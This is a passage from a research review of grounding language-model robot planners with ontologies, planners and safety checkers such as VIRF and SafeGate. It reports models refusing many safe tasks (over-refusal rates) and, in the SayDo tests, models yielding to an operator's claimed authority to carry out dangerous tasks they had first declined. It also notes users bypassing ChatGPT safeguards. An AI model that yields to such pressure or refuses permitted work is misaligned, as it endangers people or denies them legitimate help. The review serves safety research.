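| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

The 31% that OntoPlan achieved without its planner is therefore probably out of date. If a current model wrote the actions, the 57-point difference would probably shrink, perhaps by a lot.

A planner helps some models more than others. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), a method that has the model write PDDL for a planner raised GPT-5-mini's average success rate from 76.6% to 91.6% on four sets of planning tasks. GPT-5.4 also improved substantially. Gemini 3 Flash already succeeded about 97% of the time without the method and did about the same with it.

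Planners still have two advantages over language models. They typically solve a task within seconds on one processor core, while the models need large amounts of specialized hardware. When a planner fails, it usually returns nothing, whereas a model may return an invalid plan. Corrêa and colleagues discarded invalid plans, and a robot would need a similar check before moving.

Replacing every name with a random string made no difference to the planner, but GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer tasks (last column of the table). An ontology that identifies its terms by opaque codes might cause the same problem for a robot's language model, so developers should put readable names in the prompt.

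Newer models might still make OntoPlan's other errors. Most of OntoPlan's failures came from working out the objects and goal from an instruction, whereas Corrêa and colleagues gave the models the exact objects and goal.

### Agents that rarely check

Many agents have neither a planner nor an ontology and rely on the language model to keep track of the world. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated such agents on 50 tasks, including stacking blocks, moving packages and assigning hospital beds. The agents read the rules in English, while a hidden PDDL model determined whether each action was possible.

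In one setup, the model had to write the whole plan in advance. GPT-4o did best, completing 77.5% of the solvable tasks when it reasoned in writing first. In the other setup, the agent acted step by step, could look up the current state at any time, and failed immediately if it tried an impossible action. The best result there was 40%, also with GPT-4o.

The drop is surprising because the step-by-step agents could have done everything the others did. They could have retrieved the full task with four lookups, then written a complete plan and carried it out. Instead, they checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and about two-thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks ended with an impossible action. In one version, a second call to the same model reviewed each action first, but this did not help because the reviewer couldn't look up the state.

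For robots, this suggests that storing facts in an ontology helps little if the model has to decide when to consult it. OntoPlan's software gives the planner the current state every time. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues similarly recommend that a validator check every action before the agent carries it out. They did not test whether the agents would recover if the validator rejected an action.

The agents also recognized that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts. OntoPlan recognized nine out of ten impossible requests, but these mostly involved missing objects, such as a skateboard, whose absence a search can reveal. In the hidden-model tests, the tasks were impossible for less obvious reasons, for example because there was no truck in the destination city. A planner can discover this by exploring every state it can reach, if the problem is small enough.

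These results come from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and smaller versions of both. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately left out models trained to reason at length, and they ran each setup once. Current models would probably make fewer impossible moves, but nobody has repeated the test with them.

### Onto-EV-WM: the same success rate in a maze

Onto-EV-WM, published by Wang and colleagues in August 2026, compares predicted facts with the facts a task requires. It uses an ontology but no language model. The team added the ontology layer to an earlier system, EV-WM, so they could compare the two systems directly.

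In a simulated maze, the systems with and without the ontology layer both succeeded in 94% of 50 trials. The average final distance from the goal improved from 0.906 to 0.612 with the layer. A version with a larger search budget succeeded every time, possibly because of the larger budget.

A second test used short segments of recorded demonstrations in which a simulated robot arm handles objects. Replaying a segment achieved the goal 87% of the time. When a replay failed, a trained network proposed new positions for the objects or joints, and the software wrote these positions directly into the simulator. This corrected 142 of 261 failures and raised success to 94%. A real robot would have to physically move a misplaced bowl, so the result doesn't show that the robot could have recovered.

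In these corrections, the ontology mostly recorded what had gone wrong. The simulator's own success test determined which segments needed correcting, and the same network proposed every correction, whatever the diagnosis. The 94% might therefore have been the same without the ontology.

In the largest test, Onto-EV-WM succeeded on 85.00% of 10,030 simulated tasks. A baseline without the ontology reached 61.57%, but it was built on a different earlier system, DINO-WM, so the ontology was not the only difference. Wang and colleagues also list published results for other systems on the same benchmark. Two of these, GAM and π0.5, scored 85.5% and 84.6% without this ontology layer, though not under identical conditions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the ontology's effect separately.

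### Replacing an ontology-based reasoner with a language model

HARMONIC is a robot control system with one layer that decides what to do and another that moves the robot. OntoAgent, which normally makes the decisions, reasons with an ontology, stored procedures and a memory of past events. In *Why Cognitive Robotics Matters*, Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2026) replaced OntoAgent with each of six language models in turn and left the rest of the system unchanged.

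In their scenario, a ship's mechanic reports an overheating engine, and the robot helps to find the cause and then fetches a new thermostat. Before it starts searching, it is supposed to find out what the thermostat looks like and where it is. Each model did five trials with its own knowledge and five in which it could look up OntoAgent's procedures in plain English:

| | OntoAgent | Models alone | Models with procedures |
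|---|---|---|---|
| Acted before checking what it needed to know | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Invented features of the thermostat | 0% | 100% | 57% |
| Chose the right search command | 100% | 57% | 93% |
| Completed the task | 100% | 47% | 83% |

The procedures, which were ordinary text, closed about two-thirds of the gap in completed tasks. Tuan and Sanyal found something similar in business software, where plain paragraphs helped as much as a structured ontology. However, Oruganti and colleagues report that writing the procedures took about as much expert effort as building the corresponding part of the ontology.

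Access to written procedures did not make the language models reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 looked up the fetching procedure in 80% of its trials but never followed it. OntoAgent checks each step's preconditions against its stored knowledge and asks the mechanic for any missing information. Oruganti and colleagues conclude that reliable self-checking has to come from a system's architecture, not from better prompts.

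That conclusion is too broad to draw from a single scenario, particularly one that OntoAgent is designed to handle. Its scores are also not comparable with the models', because OntoAgent behaves the same way every time and the researchers used its behavior as the standard for judging the models. On another measure, they marked models down for reading the engine's service log before suggesting causes, though many mechanics would consider that sensible.

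The experiment supports checking preconditions in software, since even models from 2026 often skipped the check when instructed to make it. But a short program without an ontology could block the search until the thermostat's label and location were recorded.

### Do ontologies produce better explanations?

A robot that can explain its plans might be more reliable in practice, because people could spot its mistakes. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, recorded 18 runs in which a person and a robot arm inspected the cases of computer drives. They used logical rules to compare the runs and infer, for example, that one was faster or that another was atypical. An existing program turned these facts into text for each of the 153 pairs of runs, and gpt-oss-20b rewrote the text in simpler language.

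The language model shortened the explanations by 33%, 86% and 93% at the three levels of detail. At the highest level, the average length fell from 1,789 words to 132, and a standard readability score rose from 48 to 85. But the original text already came from the ontology, so these gains come from the language model. Measuring the ontology's contribution would have required giving the model only the recorded times and counts and comparing the results.

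They also had to show that the shorter text still meant the same thing. They used cosine similarity, which compares how often each word appears in the two texts. If u and v are the lists of word counts, then

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The average similarity was between 0.71 and 0.87, where 1 means that the proportions of words are identical. This measure ignores word order, so "Plan X is faster than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is faster than Plan X" have a similarity of 1, although one of them must be false. The scores therefore can't establish that the explanations were accurate. No users took part in the evaluation. The same researchers say in *Blending Ontologies and Language Models to Generate Sound and Natural Robot Explanations* (2026) that they plan to study how such explanations affect people's trust.

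### Which component earns which gain

| Gain | Most likely source | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| OntoPlan's success rises from 31% to 89% | a planner that receives its facts from code | a newer model might need the planner less |
| OntoPlan avoids DELTA's undeclared objects | code that builds the planning problem | an ordinary database might do as well |
| OntoPlan uses fewer tokens in large buildings | scene queries | none of note |
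| Onto-EV-WM corrects failed segments | a trained network and direct changes to the simulator | a real robot could not make these changes |
| Onto-EV-WM beats its baseline by 23 points | unknown | the systems differ in several ways |
| Models complete more tasks in HARMONIC | procedures in plain text | one scenario, with 30 trials per condition |
| Robot explanations become shorter | the language model | nobody tested whether they stayed accurate |

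It is not clear that the ontology caused any of these gains. The case is strongest for OntoPlan, where the ontology supplies the names that the queries, the goals and the planner all share. Sharing names could matter more in a larger project, where several teams would otherwise invent their own, but OntoPlan had only one team and one vocabulary.

Nam and colleagues have released their code and tasks, so other researchers could run the missing comparison. They would need a current model and two versions of OntoPlan with the same facts and planner. One version would use the ontology and its reasoner, and the other an ordinary database. If the two versions succeeded about equally often, developers could choose between them on cost and on how easily other robots could reuse the data.

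## What can these constraints contribute to robot safety?

A check against an ontology can stop a robot from starting a plan that breaks a written safety rule. A plan that passes can still be unsafe, because the check doesn't test conditions such as whether the robot has noticed that the stove is hot. In one set of simulated kitchens, a system with such a check produced no hazardous plans in 210 tasks, but people had corrected its description of each scene beforehand.

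### Writing a safety rule

Take the rule "never place a flammable object on a hot surface." The small kitchen ontology has no terms for heat or flammability, so a developer would have to add them. The rule can then define a class of dangerous situation:

```
UnsafeSurface  =  Location
                  and (hasState some Hot)
                  and (supports some Flammable)
```

A location belongs to this class if it is hot and supports at least one flammable thing. Suppose the ABox records that hob1 is a hot location and that towel1 is made of cotton, and the TBox states that everything made of cotton is flammable. A language model produces a plan to pick up the towel and put it on the hob. A program applies the effects of each action to a copy of the ABox and then runs the reasoner. After the second action, the copy contains `hob1 supports towel1`, so the reasoner puts hob1 in UnsafeSurface,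 and the program rejects the plan before the robot moves. The rule covers anything flammable, so it also applies to paper bags and wooden spoons.

The developer should not make a violation of this rule a contradiction, as it would be for the rule that nothing is both an Object and a Location. A towel on a hot hob is dangerous but possible, and a robot that finds one has to be able to record it.

### A checker for kitchen plans

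*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called VIRF that checks plans this way. In one example, the plan is to heat a pot in a microwave. The steps up to closing the door with the pot inside are harmless. When the last step turns the microwave on, the reasoner puts it in the class UnsafeMicrowaveUsage, which covers microwaves that are running with metal inside. The ABox does not include the pot's material, but the TBox includes the axiom that all pots are metal. That is false for glass pots, though here the error only makes the robot too cautious.

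VIRF then sends the language model a report that lists the dangerous step, the rule and the facts that triggered the rule. In a similar example with soup, the model responded with a plan to pour the soup into a glass bowl. If the check depends on a fact marked as unknown, VIRF asks the user.

Most of VIRF's rules come from about 40 safety documents. A language model drafted 124 rules and cited the sentences they were based on. Three experts accepted 63 of them unchanged, edited 29 and rejected 32. The researchers also wrote 13 common-sense rules by hand.

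They tested VIRF on 210 tasks in simulated kitchens, with Gemini 2.5 writing the plans:

| Setup | Hazardous plans | Tasks completed | Safe tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 11.9% | 56.8% | 16.5% |
| Model with the rules in its prompt | 0.9% | 70.5% | 21.4% |
| Checker that rejects plans without explanation | 0.0% | 63.4% | 33.0% |
| Checker that explains each rejection (VIRF) | 0.0% | 77.3% | 20.2% |

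Putting the rules in the prompt as ordinary text removed almost as many hazards as checking every plan. The explanations mainly made the system more useful, because without them the model gave up on a third of the safe tasks.

The zero in the last row depends on the model that wrote the plans as well as on the checker. When the weaker Qwen-72B wrote them, 1.3% of VIRF's final plans were hazardous, so some hazards apparently got past the same rules. Even with Gemini, if the 210 tasks were independent, zero hazardous plans would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.4%.

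The benchmark also hardly tested the rules from the safety documents. With only those rules, 11.0% of plans were hazardous, nearly as many as with no rules, whereas 1.0% were hazardous with only the handwritten rules. According to Wu and colleagues, about 45% of the benchmark's hazards come from simple acts such as throwing or dropping things. Many of the rules from the documents concern chemicals or contaminated food, and the simulator does not contain raw meat.

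### Checks during movement

A safe plan can become unsafe after the check, for example if someone turns on the hob. *Ontology-Guided Multi-Modal Perception for Trusted and Explainable Robotic Action* (De Gasperis, Facchini and Rehman) describes software that repeats the check as the scene changes. It turns each camera frame into triples and tests them against 14 SHACL shapes. It reports a violation if the robot is inside a restricted zone or moves faster than 0.5 meters per second in a caution zone. Each validation takes 10 milliseconds or less, but processing the image takes up to 200 milliseconds.

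The software was tested on recorded data, without a robot. A path planner that used the results increased its minimum distance from restricted zones by about 15%, but the violation rate stayed at 11.8%. Detecting a violation prevents it only if another part of the system stops or slows the robot.

A robot can also alert a person. HanS, an office inspection robot described in *Mutual Understanding between People and Systems via Neurosymbolic AI and Knowledge Graphs* (2025), uses rules from fire wardens' checklists. If it detects a pile of books touching an electric heater, it retrieves the facts that books are made of paper and paper is flammable, then notifies the wardens.

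### When is a plan that passes safe?

A plan that passes the towel rule will keep flammable things off hot surfaces if all of these conditions hold:

- The rule captures the hazard.
- The symbolic state matches the scene.
- The action model matches the physics.
- The controller does what the plan says.

OntoPlan's violation flag depends on the same conditions, because it covers only what happens in the modeled states. Each condition can fail in practice.

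One of VIRF's rules covers bread on a stove burner that is *on*, but a burner stays hot for a while after someone turns it off. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) tested language models in a similar situation. A robot has just switched off a hob, is holding a flammable aerosol can above it, and is told to put the can down. In the simulator, the models put the can on the hot hob in 28 of 60 runs. A rule that tested only whether the hob was on would have allowed this. Other VIRF rules test for heat, but they work only if the robot can detect it. Rules can also miss a hazard entirely. Wu and colleagues point out that a reasoner will accept a plan to put a cat in a microwave unless some rule covers cats, or living things in general.

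VIRF's own perception software scored 76.3% on naming the objects in 30 scenes and took almost three minutes per scene, so the main test used corrected facts. Wu and colleagues also tried three faulty scene descriptions: a plate that was both plastic and metal, a spray bottle with unknown contents, and a kitchen without the knife the task required. VIRF asked for clarification or refused every time. But none of these descriptions contained a plausible error, such as a steel pot recorded as ceramic, which a reasoner cannot detect.

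Missing facts can also let an unsafe plan pass. Wu and colleagues chose OWL partly because it treats a missing fact as unknown instead of false. But their published algorithm counts a plan as safe unless the reasoner finds a dangerous situation, and the reasoner cannot find a hot surface if the graph doesn't record that the surface is hot. VIRF needs extra rules for such cases, like the one for objects in a running microwave when their material is explicitly labeled as unknown.

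Suppose a developer writes in the action model that switching off a hob makes it cool. The checker would then approve putting a towel on the hob a second later. The developer could instead have the model treat every hob as hot for an hour after use, which would prevent this mistake but also keep the robot from using a hob that has already cooled.

**The controller.** In another SayDo task, the robot knocks over a bacterial culture while moving it. A plan to move a tube does not include the spill, so checking the plan would not reveal it. Similarly, all 60 plans for the real robot arm in the Meta-Ctrl experiments satisfied the rules, but nine runs failed because of perception or movement errors.

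### If 20 facts have to be right

Suppose the safety of a plan depends on 20 facts, such as which surfaces are hot and what each container is made of. If each fact is right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the probability that all of them are right is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

The checker would be working with at least one false fact in about one scene out of three. Not every false fact leads to harm, so the 67% chance that all 20 facts are right is not the probability that the plan is safe. For all 20 to be right 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

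In practice, errors often share a cause, such as poor lighting. If all 20 facts were wrong in the same 2% of scenes and right in the rest, the whole description would be right 98% of the time. If no two errors occurred in the same scene, it would be right only 1 − 20 × 0.02 = 60% of the time. An accuracy of 98% per fact is therefore compatible with an accuracy of anywhere from 60% to 98% for the whole description.

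Shared causes of error also make repeated sensing less useful. Suppose a camera and a heat sensor each miss a hot hob 2% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 0.02² = 0.04% of the time. If half of each sensor's misses have a common cause, such as a large pan that blocks both views, both miss it about 1% of the time, or 25 times as often. A second photograph from the same angle may add almost no information. The robot should treat the hob as hot if either sensor detects heat, though this will cause more false alarms.

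Uncertainty estimates can show where a robot should look again or ask a person. For example, 15 of the 20 facts might each be right with probability 0.999 and the other five with probability 0.923, for the same average of 0.98. All 20 would then be right 66% of the time. If a person correctly answered questions about the five doubtful facts, that figure would rise to 98.5%. The estimates must be reliable for this to work, because a robot that assigns high confidence to a wrong fact about the steel pot will not ask about it.

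A person's answer to a robot's question should be able to add a fact but not suspend a rule. VIRF does this by storing the answer and checking the plan again. In SayDo, when a model declined a dangerous task, a scripted operator pressed it to continue, for example by claiming authority over the decision. The models then complied about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat.

### The case for formal world models

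*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety-critical AI systems should come with a guarantee based on three components. A world model predicts the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. VIRF has a simple version of each: a description of the scene and of what actions do, a set of dangerous classes, and a reasoner.

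Their main argument is that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Tests are also weak evidence about conditions unlike those tested. A proof can cover cases that nobody tested, and outsiders can examine its assumptions.

One objection is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. The household hazards in SayDo, for example, include a curtain just above a candle and a toy box that is the only free place to put a knife. A developer can prove that a plan is safe in a model of the kitchen, but not that the model includes everything in the kitchen that affects safety.

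Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For people, whose behavior is hard to predict, the model can allow a range of actions, and the verifier can require the plan to be safe for all of them. This works if someone knows ε or the right range. In an unfamiliar kitchen, however, a developer would have to estimate ε from other kitchens, which is the same weakness that Dalrymple and colleagues find in testing. The bound also weakens quickly as plans get longer. With ε = 0.001, a 1,000-step plan has a guaranteed probability of safety of only about 37%.

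They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate world models must be possible. This argument does not help much with household robots, because a clumsy robot can start a fire without an accurate world model.

Their most convincing reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes these assumptions explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but a developer still needs evidence from the actual environment that they are true.

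Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring a system for signs that its world model is wrong, with a backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state. Simply switching off a self-driving car or a robot carrying a pan of hot oil can be dangerous. For robots in homes, this may be the most useful part of the proposal, because it prepares for errors in the world model.

### Reachability and reversibility

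Some safety methods use a world model to calculate what could happen next, without a list of hazards. A state is *reachable* if some sequence of actions leads to it, and an action is *reversible* if a later sequence can restore the earlier state. Djaffal and colleagues point out that programs compute these properties on the model, not on the situation it describes.

Suppose a model of the kitchen contains two states, glass intact and glass broken, and an action, Drop, that leads from the first to the second. The real robot cannot repair the glass. If a language model adds an invented action, Repair, the program will find a way from broken back to intact and label dropping the glass as reversible. If the language model leaves out Drop, the program will find no way for the glass to break.

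A developer cannot use one model to be cautious about both which states the robot can reach and which actions it can reverse. Caution about reachability means including every transition that could occur. If the model contains all the real transitions, any state that is unreachable in the model is also unreachable in reality. But the extra transitions can make irreversible actions look reversible. To be cautious about reversibility, the developer has to include only ways back that the robot can certainly use.

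Language models invent and omit structure when they write world models, and even naming a country in the prompt can change the result. Djaffal and colleagues did not measure how much these errors change reversibility or the plans a planner would choose.

### Benefits without a full guarantee

A check in separate software does not depend on the language model behaving safely. Alt gave six models 11 tasks in which something in the scene makes an otherwise harmless instruction harmful. Hazardous actions occurred in 14% of runs when the models answered questions in chat and in 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm. Only the three open-weight models became less safe when controlling the arm. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, while the two GPT models stayed at or below 10% in every setting.

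Across all settings, the models flagged the hazard before acting in 73% of the unsafe runs. A separate program could turn such a warning into a fact and block the action. It would need another source for hazards that the model does not mention. When a model controlled a robot step by step, it did not mention the hazard in 32% of the unsafe runs.

A program can also reject commands that the ontology does not define. If a model writes *toss* and the robot has only PutDown, the robot does nothing. This stops the robot from carrying out improvised commands but not from carrying out permitted ones in harmful ways, such as putting a towel down on a hot hob.

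Readable logs are another benefit because they help people find mistakes in the rules as well as in the robot's behavior. In an example from De Gasperis and colleagues, a robot entered a restricted zone at 1.28 meters per second, and according to the log, slowing to 0.5 meters per second would satisfy the constraint. But one of the rules in their paper makes entering a restricted zone a violation at any speed. A reader can notice the discrepancy and ask which rule is wrong, which would be much harder from a risk score alone.

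A checker can block most of an agent's unsafe actions, and the agent may still complete few of its tasks safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of ways to specify, verify and enforce safe behavior. In one study, researchers blocked 94% of the unsafe actions of software agents that handle transactions. In most settings, the agents still finished less than 5% of their tasks correctly and without a safety violation, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. In a study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most such findings as very low, because each rests on only one or two studies. It makes sense for robot developers to measure how many tasks the robot completes safely, as well as how many actions the checker blocks.

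### Safety standards and EU machinery law

Developers can take rules from safety standards. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) presents SafeGate, which checks commands before a robot executes them. SafeGate draws on ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, and ISO 12100, which covers assessing and reducing the risks of machinery. The researchers tested it on 230 written tasks, in 30 simulated scenarios and on a physical robot.

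A check based on a standard does not show that the robot complies with that standard. ISO 12100 and EU machinery law both require a risk assessment of the whole machine, including hazards such as crushing and electric shock that a check on household plans does not cover. An ontology check could be one protective measure in such an assessment. To justify relying on it, a manufacturer would also need evidence about the physical robot, such as how often its sensors miss a hot surface and how quickly its arm stops.
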